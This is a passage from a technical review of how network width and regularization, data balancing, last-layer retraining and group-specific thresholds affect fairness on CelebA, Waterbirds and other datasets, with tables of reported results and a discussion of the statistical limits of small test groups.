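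$$\tilde{L} = |L - b| + b,$$

where $b$ is a small positive number called the flood level. When $L$ is above $b$, the formula equals $L$ and training proceeds as usual. When $L$ is below $b$, the formula equals $2b - L$, so reducing it means raising $L$.

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, a loss of $\theta^2$ and a flood level of 0.1, and each step changes $\theta$ by 0.1 times the gradient. At $\theta = 0.35$ the loss is 0.123, which is above the flood level, so the next step lowers $\theta$ to 0.28 and the loss to 0.078. The loss is now below the flood level, so the following step raises $\theta$ to 0.336 and the loss to 0.113. The loss continues to move up and down around 0.1.

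Ishida and colleagues argue that weight decay and early stopping control the training loss only indirectly. A weak penalty may not keep the loss above zero, and the best time to stop depends on the randomness of each run. But flooding also needs tuning, because developers seldom know the right flood level in advance. *Jitter* (2021) argues that searching for this level is slow and that the best level may change during training.

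A flooded network can still classify every training example correctly, because an average loss of 0.1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 90% for the right label. The FNR gap on the training data could then be zero even though blond women and blond men receive different scores. MinDiff would still penalize that difference because it compares scores, while a penalty on the error rates themselves would be zero.

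### MinDiff with regularization on CelebA

Veldanda and colleagues combined MinDiff with each of these methods. They applied the flooding formula only to the cross-entropy loss, so that training could keep reducing the MinDiff penalty. The table shows fairness-constrained test error on CelebA, with 95% intervals. The FNR gap is limited to 10 points, and MinDiff is at its strongest setting ($\lambda = 1.5$).

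| Added to MinDiff | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.36 ± 0.35% | 6.54 ± 0.18% | 6.07 ± 0.20% |
| Weight decay, 0.001 | 5.82 ± 0.20% | 6.53 ± 0.16% | 5.08 ± 0.15% |
| Weight decay, 0.1 | 6.15 ± 0.15% | 5.82 ± 0.16% | 6.57 ± 0.10% |
| Early stopping on cross-entropy | 6.37 ± 0.25% | 5.63 ± 0.30% | 4.70 ± 0.07% |
| Flooding, $b = 0.05$ | 6.28 ± 0.25% | 6.30 ± 0.23% | 5.49 ± 0.17% |
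| Flooding, $b = 0.1$ | 6.30 ± 0.30% | 5.25 ± 0.25% | 4.67 ± 0.12% |

At width 64, adding either early stopping or flooding at 0.1 to MinDiff prevents about 275 mistakes on the test set. Flooding misclassifies about six fewer photographs than early stopping, and the intervals overlap almost entirely, although Veldanda and colleagues call flooding the best method for large networks on CelebA.

Neither method does much at width 5, probably because the loss of a network that small rarely falls to the flood level. The lowest error at that width is 5.82%, or 5.66% with a weaker MinDiff penalty and stronger weight decay. The best wide network's error is about one percentage point lower than the best small network's, which is good evidence that width itself did not make MinDiff fail.

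The tables include no regularized networks without MinDiff, so it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from MinDiff. The flooded network's error of 4.67% is lower than the 4.99% that the plain width-64 network reached with no limit on its gap. Enforcing a limit normally raises error, so regularization probably made the network more accurate overall. The results at other MinDiff strengths help separate the two effects.

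| Width 64, added to MinDiff | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1.0$ | $\lambda = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.88% | 6.06% | 6.07% |
| Weight decay, 0.001 | 6.25% | 5.90% | 5.08% |
| Early stopping on cross-entropy | 5.45% | 4.79% | 4.70% |
| Flooding, $b = 0.05$ | 6.16% | 5.87% | 5.49% |
| Flooding, $b = 0.1$ | 4.80% | 4.77% | 4.67% |

Without regularization, a stronger MinDiff penalty slightly raises the error. With early stopping, mild weight decay or flooding at 0.05, a stronger penalty lowers the error, which suggests that MinDiff is working again. With flooding at 0.1, the penalty's strength hardly affects the error. Either flooding at this level produces most of the improvement by itself, or the weakest penalty is already strong enough.

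The 10-point limit may not hold on new photographs, because Veldanda and colleagues chose the decision thresholds on the validation set, which includes only 182 blond men.

### Waterbirds and small batches

The ranking differed on Waterbirds. Early stopping and weight decay substantially lowered fairness-constrained error in all the over-parameterized models and in those just below the interpolation threshold. Flooding helped only slightly. With $\lambda = 0.5$, early stopping was best at every width, and with $\lambda = 1.5$ either early stopping or weight decay was best, by small margins. Veldanda and colleagues do not explain why flooding did so much better on CelebA. They tried only two flood levels, and perhaps neither suited the Waterbirds model.

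Veldanda and colleagues also reduced the batch size from 128 to 32 and 8. On both datasets, this helped only near the interpolation threshold. The noisier training moved the threshold to a greater width, so MinDiff worked in a few more models, but the widest ones still fit their training data perfectly. In the abstract of the published version, they describe MinDiff as very sensitive to batch size in under-parameterized models. Their experiments support this only for models close to the threshold, since the smallest ones hardly benefited.

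### Strong penalties in reweighted networks

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues repeated their width experiments with a strong penalty on the parameters. They set it to 0.1, compared with 0.0001 in the original CelebA runs and almost nothing in the Waterbirds models and the simulation. The wide networks no longer reached zero training error. With reweighting, their worst-group error was much lower on all three datasets, but their average error was higher. Results for small models changed little, and ordinary training still produced high worst-group error at every width.

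However, extra width still did some harm on CelebA and in the simulation, where an under-parameterized model had the lowest worst-group error even with the strong penalty. On Waterbirds, larger models did better. They also did better in the simulation when the penalty was raised to 10, so a penalty of 0.1 may have been too weak there.

Sagawa and colleagues did not test other penalties on CelebA, because each would have required a new learning rate and too much computing time. The one strong penalty they tested required a learning rate 100 times smaller than the original, and they kept the number of epochs the same. The CelebA networks therefore learned more slowly, which may also have had an effect similar to early stopping.

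On CelebA, a small network did best with reweighting and a wide one did best with MinDiff. These results are compatible because they use different measures of error. Worst-group error depends almost entirely on blond men. Fairness-constrained error is an average over everyone, so once the FNR gap is within the limit, a wide network can lower it by making fewer mistakes on the much larger groups.

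### Tuning and group labels

The right amount of regularization depends on the dataset, the width of the network and the method. Weight decay of 0.1 lowered fairness-constrained error at width 19 but raised it at width 64. The choice of loss to monitor also matters. When Veldanda and colleagues stopped training according to the total validation loss, which includes the MinDiff penalty, the error was 6.80% at width 64, worse than with no early stopping, and 8.65% at width 5. A likely reason is that an untrained network gives both groups similar scores, so the penalty grows as the network learns and can make the total loss rise too soon.

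Deciding when to stop from cross-entropy alone requires no group labels, but finding out which regularizer works, and at what strength, requires measuring errors by group on validation data. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) reports that worst-group test accuracy on CelebA can fluctuate widely between epochs, and recommends using a validation set to decide when to stop. The gap between training and test accuracy in the worst group can also begin to widen very early, so stopping just before a perfect fit may be too late.

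A choice that looks good on validation data may not do well on test data. In their 2026 benchmark, Tan and colleagues ran 100 to 200 searches for each method on each dataset, then classified the selected model by whether it helped or harmed each group compared with ordinary training. For GapReg, a fairness penalty, the validation and test classifications matched on only two of seven datasets.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

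Tan and colleagues also tested weight decay and batch size under ordinary training. Tuning weight decay changed accuracy in the worse-off group by 0.1 points on CelebA and 0.8 on Waterbirds, both within the variation between runs. They suggest devoting less of the tuning budget to it. This is consistent with the earlier results, because they tested penalties only up to 0.01, their networks already used early stopping, and the objective did not favor any group.

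Changing the batch size from 32 to 1,024 made almost no difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the equalized odds score rose from 73.9 at a batch size of 32 to 75.7 at 128, then fell to 66.5 at 256 and 64.0 at 1,024.

Penalizing the absolute size of the parameters instead of their square raised the Waterbirds equalized odds score from 66.5 to 88.8, but probably by levelling down. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 77.5%, about what a classifier would get by always answering "landbird", and such a classifier would score a perfect 100 on equalized odds.

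*FairDropout* instead lets the network memorize, but only in neurons that can be switched off after training. In the CelebA test, a fifth of the channels in one layer of a ResNet-50 are active for every training photograph. Each photograph also has its own fixed random selection from the remaining channels, which the network can use to memorize that photograph. After training, the method switches off all the remaining channels.

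When the neurons that *FairDropout* reserves for memorization were left on, worst-group test accuracy levelled off at about 45%, as under ordinary training, but it was about 80% when they were switched off. Switching them off is therefore another way to limit the harm from memorization, besides regularization that keeps the loss above zero. The 80% is still below the 88.3% that group DRO reached with early stopping, but *FairDropout* does not need group labels for the training data.

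## Balancing the data or correcting the trained model

Weight decay, early stopping and flooding keep a wide network's training loss above zero. Other methods let the network fit its training data perfectly. Some balance the training set beforehand, while others correct the trained network by refitting its last layer or changing the score needed for a positive prediction. Several of these methods reduce a large network's worst-group error on CelebA and Waterbirds to about 15% or less, but the network usually makes more mistakes in the larger groups.

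### Discarding examples from the larger groups

In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues repeated their width experiments with subsampling, which cut every group to the size of the smallest and left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. They trained for 500 epochs instead of 50, but each epoch used so few photographs that this came to only about a third as many training steps.

Extra width had raised worst-group error with reweighting, but with subsampling it lowered both worst-group and average error on CelebA, on Waterbirds and in the simulation.

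| CelebA network | Training photographs | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1, reweighting | 162,770 | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Width 96, ordinary training | 162,770 | 4.6% | Over 50% |
| Over-parameterized, subsampling | 5,548 | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The subsampled network did 10 points better on its worst group than the best small reweighted network, and no worse on average. Subsampling also needed little tuning. In models with 10,000 random features, it gave a reasonable worst-group error for most strengths of the penalty on large parameters, whereas reweighting worked well only with a strong penalty.

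According to the memorization argument, discarding examples works where shrinking their weights does not because a wide network still has to fit every remaining example, however small its weight. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 points are in the minority, and the core feature alone is wrong for about 16% of points.

| Training set | To memorize if the model uses the core feature | To memorize if it uses the spurious feature | Fewer with |
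|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 points, with any weights | about 159 | 50 | Spurious feature |
| 100 points, after subsampling | about 16 | 50 | Core feature |

Subsampling keeps every minority point, so the model still needs as much memorization as before to rely on the spurious feature, but a tenth as much to rely on the core feature. In the regression theory of Maity and colleagues, balancing the groups would also help the minority by moving the learned rule halfway between the two groups' own rules.

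On CelebA, the change in correlation probably matters more than the number of images. Half of the men in the subsampled set are blond, so being male is no longer evidence against blond hair. But half of all the people in it are blond, compared with 15% in the full set, so a network trained on it will label more people blond. This probably accounts for much of the rise in average error from 4.6% to 11.1%, or about 1,300 more mistakes on the test set.

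### Balancing compared with more elaborate methods

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether group DRO and similar methods do better than simply balancing the data. They fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT models on MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. They reweighted by drawing examples from small groups more often instead of multiplying the loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Its last column gives the average change across the four datasets when they allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping.

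| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | Average of four datasets | Change with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 73.5% | −9.4 points |
| Reweighting by group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 78.4% | −12.0 points |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 78.8% | −1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 80.5% | −10.3 points |

Subsampling came within two points of group DRO and was the only method that hardly depended on regularization, as expected from the memorization argument. An epoch also took 5 minutes instead of 39.

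Ordinary training did far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments. The difference probably comes from tuning, because Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell 15.6 points for ordinary training and 10.4 for subsampling. They conclude that group labels matter more for selecting a model than for training it.

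They also suggest that reweighting with early stopping works because it resembles subsampling. A network stopped early has trained on each image of a blond man many times but not yet on every other image. They estimate that their best reweighted CelebA network trained on only 44% of the majority examples, but by their formula that is the share after about one epoch. The network trained for about six epochs, which gives a share of about 97%, so the resemblance is weak on CelebA.

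### Retraining the last layer

The early layers of an image classifier turn a photograph into a list of features, and the last layer combines those features into a score. In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) argue that an over-parameterized network's bias against rare groups can lie almost entirely in that last layer. When they plotted the features of ordinarily trained networks, the groups formed fairly distinct clusters, and the scores of the rare groups were consistently shifted relative to the others. If a network separates blond men from non-blond men but scores the blond men too low, a developer can correct the scores without retraining the whole network.

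Menon and colleagues propose two corrections. One freezes the features and retrains only the last layer, for instance on a subsampled training set. The other leaves the network unchanged and sets a separate decision threshold for each value of the attribute, chosen on validation data. On CelebA and Waterbirds, they find both competitive with methods that change the training itself. They also find that larger models, once corrected, could improve worst-group error as well as average error, and so see no need to give up over-parameterized networks.

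Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested more directly whether networks learn the core feature. They trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images, then evaluated them on ordinary images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

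| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even a network trained without any images of waterbirds on land could recognize the birds once the background was removed. Some of that ability came from pretraining, because these networks started from ImageNet weights and ImageNet includes many birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar result in networks trained from random weights on images made of two stacked pictures, with a simple digit as the spurious feature. Some of these networks classified none of the worst group correctly, yet a new linear classifier on their outputs from the feature layer could still recover the core feature. The new classifier failed only when the digit matched the label in every training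 image and the core feature was much harder to learn, such as the difference between a car and a truck.

Deep feature reweighting trains a network in the ordinary way, discards its last layer and fits a new one to group-balanced validation data. The size of the smallest validation group limits each balanced subset to 532 images on Waterbirds and 728 on CelebA. The last layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 features as input, so this layer alone has more parameters than there are examples to fit it. The method therefore adds a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, and averages the weights fitted to ten random balanced subsets.

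| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Retraining only the last layer worked about as well as group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training image. On the CelebA test set, the retrained layer classifies about 75 more blond men correctly than the original layer but makes about 800 more mistakes overall.

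Kirichenko and colleagues also found that held-out data work much better for this than the training data that Menon and colleagues reused. A likely reason is that a network's features for photographs it has memorized are unusually easy to separate, so they don't represent its features for new photographs well.

### Applying a fairness penalty to the last layer

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, combined last-layer retraining with fairness penalties. They first checked that a ResNet-18 trained normally on CelebA had learned about hair. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary photographs was 26.8%. After they refitted the last layer on 428 cut-out pictures of hair, this rose to 86.3% on other hair cut-outs, slightly above the accuracy of a network trained on balanced data.

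They then applied a penalty for violations of equalized odds to either the whole network or only its last layer. The gap in the table is the difference between men and women in false positive rate or true positive rate, whichever is larger, averaged over 20 runs. Accuracy is weighted.

| Part trained | Data | Penalty | Training gap | Test gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Training set | Yes | 0.0 | 49.9 | 91.4% |
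| Last layer | Validation set | No | 30.8 | 32.7 | 91.3% |
| Last layer | Validation set | Yes | 17.7 | 15.3 | 90.1% |
| Last layer | Balanced set | No | 10.0 | 20.7 | 90.8% |
| Last layer | Balanced set | Yes | 3.1 | 10.7 | 89.2% |

Applying the penalty to the whole network produces the failure that Veldanda and colleagues found with MinDiff. In the last layer, however, the penalty cuts the test gap by about half on either set of data, and accuracy falls by less than two points.

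One reason is that the last layer of a ResNet-18 has only about 1,000 parameters, too few to fit the 19,867 validation photographs perfectly. Some errors remain, so the penalty still has a gap to reduce. The earlier layers were also never trained on those photographs, so the gap on them is close to the gap on new ones. Wald and colleagues applied the same principle by having the second stage of their method fit only two numbers. The balanced set is a less reliable guide, because its test gap is at least twice its training gap. Most of its photographs of blond men probably come from the original training set, so the network has already memorized them.

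A small number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation, though. Mao and colleagues also applied the penalty to one larger block of layers at a time, using the balanced set of 6,276 photographs. The test gap was only 7.1 points for the first block of a ResNet-18, which has about 148,000 parameters, and 13.5 points for the fourth, which has more than 8 million. The last layer's gap in the same comparison was 10.9 points. Balanced data probably explains part of the effect that they attribute to the last layer's small size. The results also suggest that the last layer is a convenient place to correct the bias, but that other layers can be used too.

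The method also narrowed the gap on UTKFace, another face dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person is over 35. The test gap fell from 14.1 points with the penalty on the whole network to 2.6 points with balanced data and the penalty on the last layer, while accuracy fell from 80.4% to 78.1%.

### Separate thresholds

Changing the threshold requires no training. In a hypothetical example, a network scores 1,000 women and 1,000 men. As in CelebA, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond.

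| Score | Blond women | Non-blond women | Blond men | Non-blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 216 | 38 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 14 | 92 | 8 | 95 |
| Below 0.1 | 10 | 630 | 2 | 880 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the network misses 10% of the blond women and half of the blond men. Lowering the men's threshold to 0.1 closes that gap.

| Threshold for women | Threshold for men | FNR gap | False positives, women | False positives, men | All errors |
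|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 points | 38 | 5 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 38 | 100 | 164 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 points | 130 | 100 | 242 |

After the change, the classifier correctly labels 8 more blond men but mislabels 95 more men who are not blond. There are 49 non-blond men for every blond one, so even a small rise in the false positive rate for non-blond men means many errors. Worst-group error still falls, from 50% to about 10%. Lowering the threshold for everyone closes most of the gap without using gender, but it mislabels 92 more women.

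The trade-off can be better with real scores. In the width-64 CelebA network that Veldanda and colleagues trained without a penalty, separate thresholds that held the FNR gap to 10 points on validation data added only about 150 mistakes on the test set. But their procedure searches for the lowest total error, and it may close part of the gap by raising the threshold for women, which would increase their FNR.

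### Data, group labels and the law

Discarding data does the most harm when the spurious feature is weak. On MultiNLI, subsampling keeps about 9,000 of 206,000 sentence pairs, and its worst-group accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that words like "never" help with only a small part of that dataset, so removing the correlation helps less than losing the examples hurts. Last-layer retraining largely avoids this problem because the features still come from the full training set. With the same kind of network, it beat subsampling by 2.7 points on CelebA and 3.8 on Waterbirds, although it also trained on the validation images.

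All these methods use group labels at some stage. Last-layer retraining needs them only for the data used to refit the layer. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) also uses them only on a separate part of the data. This takes less work than labeling 162,770 photographs, but a developer who wants 182 blond men still has to find them among nearly 20,000 people.

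LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reduce the requirement further in *Towards last-layer retraining for group robustness with fewer annotations*. They found that retraining the last layer can greatly improve worst-group accuracy even when the worst group makes up only a small part of the new data. They needed group labels only to choose among models.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out that many last-layer methods are also sensitive to mistakes in the labels, and propose a correction that works with existing methods. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that some ways of dividing the data into groups make these methods do worse than no correction. A developer who balances men and women could therefore leave the same inequality between the groups that the network actually confuses.

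Unlike subsampling and last-layer retraining, separate thresholds also require knowing each person's attribute at prediction time, and using it may be unlawful. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, which could rule out separate thresholds in a hiring system. Labeling hair color in photographs raises no such problem, so success on CelebA is weak evidence that a developer could use the method where fairness matters most.

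Methods that avoid both group labels and retraining remain much weaker. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) tests one that corrects a frozen network as it makes predictions. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. The paper compares these results with the 92.9% and 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for last-layer retraining in 2022. The two methods used networks of different sizes on Waterbirds, but both used a ResNet-50 on CelebA, where the gap is more than 34 points.

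## How far the Waterbirds and CelebA results carry

Most of the evidence on width and fairness comes from Waterbirds and CelebA. Both datasets can reveal effects as large as those in the reweighting experiments, but CelebA's test set has too few blond men to reliably measure differences of a few percentage points. On other data, larger networks have mostly done no worse than smaller ones on disadvantaged groups. But those studies rarely combine a range of widths with reweighting or a fairness penalty, so they mostly don't test the disputed cases.

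### How small an effect the test sets can detect

CelebA's test set has only 180 photographs of blond men. If a network misclassifies 45% of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate extends

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{180}} \approx 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

either way. On Waterbirds, the 642 test images of waterbirds on land give an interval of about 4 points either way.

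Averaging ten training runs reduces the variation that comes from training, but it does not remove this error, because every run is tested on the same 180 photographs. If those photographs happen to be unusually difficult, all ten runs will score too low. An interval based only on the spread between runs is therefore too narrow.

Even 7 points is probably too small a margin, because CelebA has about 20 photographs per person on average. A network that misses one picture of a blond actor is likely to miss others of him, so 180 photographs contain less information than photographs of 180 different men would. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in chest X-rays in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. When they accounted for repeated images of the same patient, the difference in sensitivity (one minus the false negative rate) expected by chance between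 groups was typically 1.44 times as large. The same factor would widen the CelebA interval to about 10 points either way.

Comparisons between two networks are somewhat more precise, because both misclassify many of the same photographs. If two networks each misclassify 45% of the blond men and disagree on one photograph in six, the interval for the difference between their error rates is about 6 points either way. This does not account for people who appear in more than one photograph.

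Sagawa and colleagues found a rise of at least 34 points with reweighting, which is far outside these intervals. Most of MinDiff's effects on CelebA are not far outside them, so the test set cannot show whether the penalty's effect fades gradually or stops at the interpolation threshold. The flat CelebA curves under ordinary training rule out a large harm from width, but not a change of four or five points.

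Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, 2025) propose replacing fixed limits on the gap between groups with a statistical test that accounts for group size. They use a normal approximation for large groups and Bayesian simulation for small ones. They also calculate the smallest group in which a test could detect discrimination. If a classifier gives 90% of people a negative prediction, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them get negative predictions, because a fairly treated group of 35 would still be all negative about 2.5% of the time. Blond men in CelebA are well above that minimum, but a narrower group, such as blond men over 60, might not be.

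### Labels, backgrounds and very small networks

Some of CelebA's labels are wrong, as *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) points out. Even a low error rate could distort the results for blond men, because non-blond men outnumber them by 42 to 1 in the test set. If annotators had marked just 0.5% of the non-blond men as blond, about 38 of the 180 "blond men" would not be blond, and a perfect classifier would have a worst-group error of 21%. The problem is probably less severe, since the best methods agree with the labels on about 90% of this group. Wrong labels could also affect the comparison between widths, because only a wide network can memorize them in training.

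Waterbirds depends heavily on its creators' choice to put 95% of the birds on a matching background. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* reports results for ordinary training on versions with other percentages.

| Training birds on a matching background | Worst-group accuracy | Mean accuracy of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| 80% | 83.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
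| 95% | 71.3% | 85.6% |
| 99% | 48.7% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 30.3% | 66.8% |

The experiments that combined width with reweighting or MinDiff used only the 95% version, so they do not show how the harm changes with the strength of the spurious feature.

In those experiments, Sagawa, Veldanda, Wald and their colleagues also all fitted random features to the output of a frozen ResNet-18. Their agreement shows the result is reproducible in that set-up, but they did not test it independently in networks that learn their own features.

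The CelebA experiments do train whole networks, but the under-parameterized ones are tiny. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters at its standard width and about 330,000 at width 11, where Veldanda and colleagues place the threshold. Few developers would use such a small network except on a device with very little memory. In practice, most choose between over-parameterized networks.

Methods that work on Waterbirds may also do little on images of people. In the 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues, retraining the last layer raised the equalized odds score on Waterbirds from 66.5 to 97.8, and accuracy on the worse-off background from 84.2% to 89.1%. For detecting wavy hair in CelebA, it changed neither measure by more than 0.1 points. Accuracy in the worse-off group fell on three other datasets of people. Tan and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations may be easier to fix than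 the subtler differences between demographic groups, and advise caution in using Waterbirds to evaluate fairness.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) introduces Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and a set of animal and plant photographs from Asia and Europe in which the continent is too hard to recognize to serve as a shortcut. If width does harm because of the spurious feature, the harm should appear on Citybirds but not on the animal and plant photographs.

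### Network size on other datasets

The broadest evidence from other datasets is Tan and colleagues' comparison of ResNets under ordinary training. The table shows performance in the worse-off of two groups and the gap between the groups, using accuracy in percent for all datasets except the two skin datasets, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, which use AUC.

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Worse-off group, 18 layers | Worse-off group, 101 layers | Gap, 18 layers | Gap, 101 layers |
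|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair | Gender | 83.8 | 83.6 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 91.8 | 92.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FairFace | Race | Gender | 66.3 | 68.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Facet | Visible face | Gender | 64.3 | 63.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| HAM10000 | Malignant lesion | Age | 84.7 | 85.4 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Malignant lesion | Skin type | 88.4 | 88.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 84.2 | 88.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

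The gap is wider in the larger network on five datasets and narrower on two, but it never changes by more than 0.7 points. Every change is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the 18-layer network.

The standard deviation of the equalized odds score across the four network sizes was 5.8 points on Waterbirds and at most 2.0 on every other dataset. Waterbirds may therefore exaggerate how much network size affects fairness between groups of people.

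The comparison mainly varies depth. The 18- and 34-layer networks have the same number of channels, and the 50- and 101-layer networks use a different type of block with wider outputs. All four started from pretrained weights, were trained with early stopping and were probably large enough to fit most of these datasets, so the comparison also provides little evidence about crossing the interpolation threshold.

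Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, varied width in networks about as small as the smallest in the CelebA experiments. They trained versions of a plain convolutional network with 4 to 64 channels in the first block, giving 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters. They used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, with 500 training images per class.

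| | 4 channels | 64 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all classes | 41.7% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy, five hardest classes | 10.2% | 52.6% |
| Accuracy, five easiest classes | 78.3% | 94.0% |

Extra width helped the hardest classes most, but classes are not demographic groups. All the CIFAR-100 classes are equally common, and the hardest include lookalikes such as maple and oak trees, which more capacity can help a network tell apart. Blond men in CelebA are instead hard to classify because their gender is evidence for the wrong label.

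Alnemari and colleagues also emphasize that small and large networks make different mistakes, since both misclassify only 35% of the images that at least one of them gets wrong. Most of that difference reflects the large network's higher accuracy. By their figures, the large network is right and the small one wrong on about 37% of the test images, while the reverse is true of only about 3%. This is evidence that widening a network under ordinary training need not make it misclassify many images that a smaller one gets right, although the 3% could still matter if they came mostly from one group.

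### Worst-group accuracy and the decision threshold

Worst-group accuracy is hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of groups, because the lowest measured accuracy tends to fall by chance as the number of groups grows. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on every group, and each group has 100 test images. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of 4 points from chance alone, and the lowest of many will usually be well below 80%.

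| Number of groups | Expected worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 75.9% |
| 16 | 72.9% |
| 100 | 70.0% |
| 400 | 68.1% |

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, give a formula for this effect. If accuracy across $K^2$ groups has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is about

$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\log K^2}.$$

This overstates the drop when there are few groups, giving 73.3% instead of 75.9% for four groups, but the direction is right. CelebA and Waterbirds have only four groups each, so chance has a limited effect on their worst-group figures. Chance would matter much more in an audit that divided people by gender, age and skin type together.

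Mussard and colleagues studied larger numbers of groups by redrawing photographs in up to 20 artistic and natural styles, with each class appearing mostly in one style. With 12 classes and 12 styles, ordinary training did about as well on the worst group as the methods that balance classes or retrain on difficult examples. They conclude that diversity reduces bias. However, they kept each minority group at 10% of the size of the dominant one, so adding styles also weakened the correlation between class and style. The dominant style accounts for 91% of a class when there are two styles but only 48% when there are 12. The weaker correlation could explain much of the improvement.

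Noise in the worst group also makes it harder to choose a model. With eight classes and eight styles, choosing settings by the average of the three worst groups, rather than by the single worst group, gave higher worst-group accuracy on new data for five of six datasets.

Differences in error rates between groups also depend on the decision threshold. A network can make more errors on one group because it ranks that group's images less accurately, or because it gives the whole group higher or lower scores. Lotfinia and colleagues separated the two in 117 chest X-ray models, each a linear classifier on the features of a frozen image network. Within each of two hospitals, no model's AUC, which measures ranking, differed significantly between race groups. But false positive rates at the shared threshold differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences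 were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition.

The group with the fewest false alarms often also had the most missed conditions. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model raised false alarms on 13% of healthy X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients. It detected conditions in 50% of positive X-rays from Hispanic patients and 70% of those from White patients. A general difference in scores between the two groups would produce this pattern.

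The AUC results do not prove that ranking was equal, because the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. At the first hospital, the median difference in AUC was 0.060, and a difference usually had to exceed about 0.082 to count as significant.

The same distinction applies to width on CelebA. If extra width lowers the scores of all men, the network will miss more blond men even if it ranks them above non-blond men just as reliably. Researchers could tell this apart from poorer ranking by reporting the ranking quality among men at each width.

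### Large pretrained models

Large vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, have shown no consistent benefit from size. Tan and colleagues tested several families without further training by asking questions such as whether the person in a photo has wavy hair. The table gives averages over five of their datasets, from the smallest model in each family to the largest.

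| Family | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy in worse-off group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7, 13, 34 | 66.1%, 66.6%, 66.9% | 3.9, 5.7, 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7, 32, 72 | 75.7%, 68.2%, 76.3% | 2.9, 7.7, 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 61.6%, 72.6%, 74.4% | 10.5, 2.1, 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11, 90 | 69.3%, 70.5% | 10.1, 11.1 |

On average, the largest model in every family was more accurate on the worse-off group than the smallest, but in three of the four families it also had a wider accuracy gap between the groups. Whether size helped therefore depends on the measure. Some individual results also fell sharply with size. On CelebA, accuracy in the worse-off group was 78.0% for the smaller Llama model and 68.8% for the larger one.

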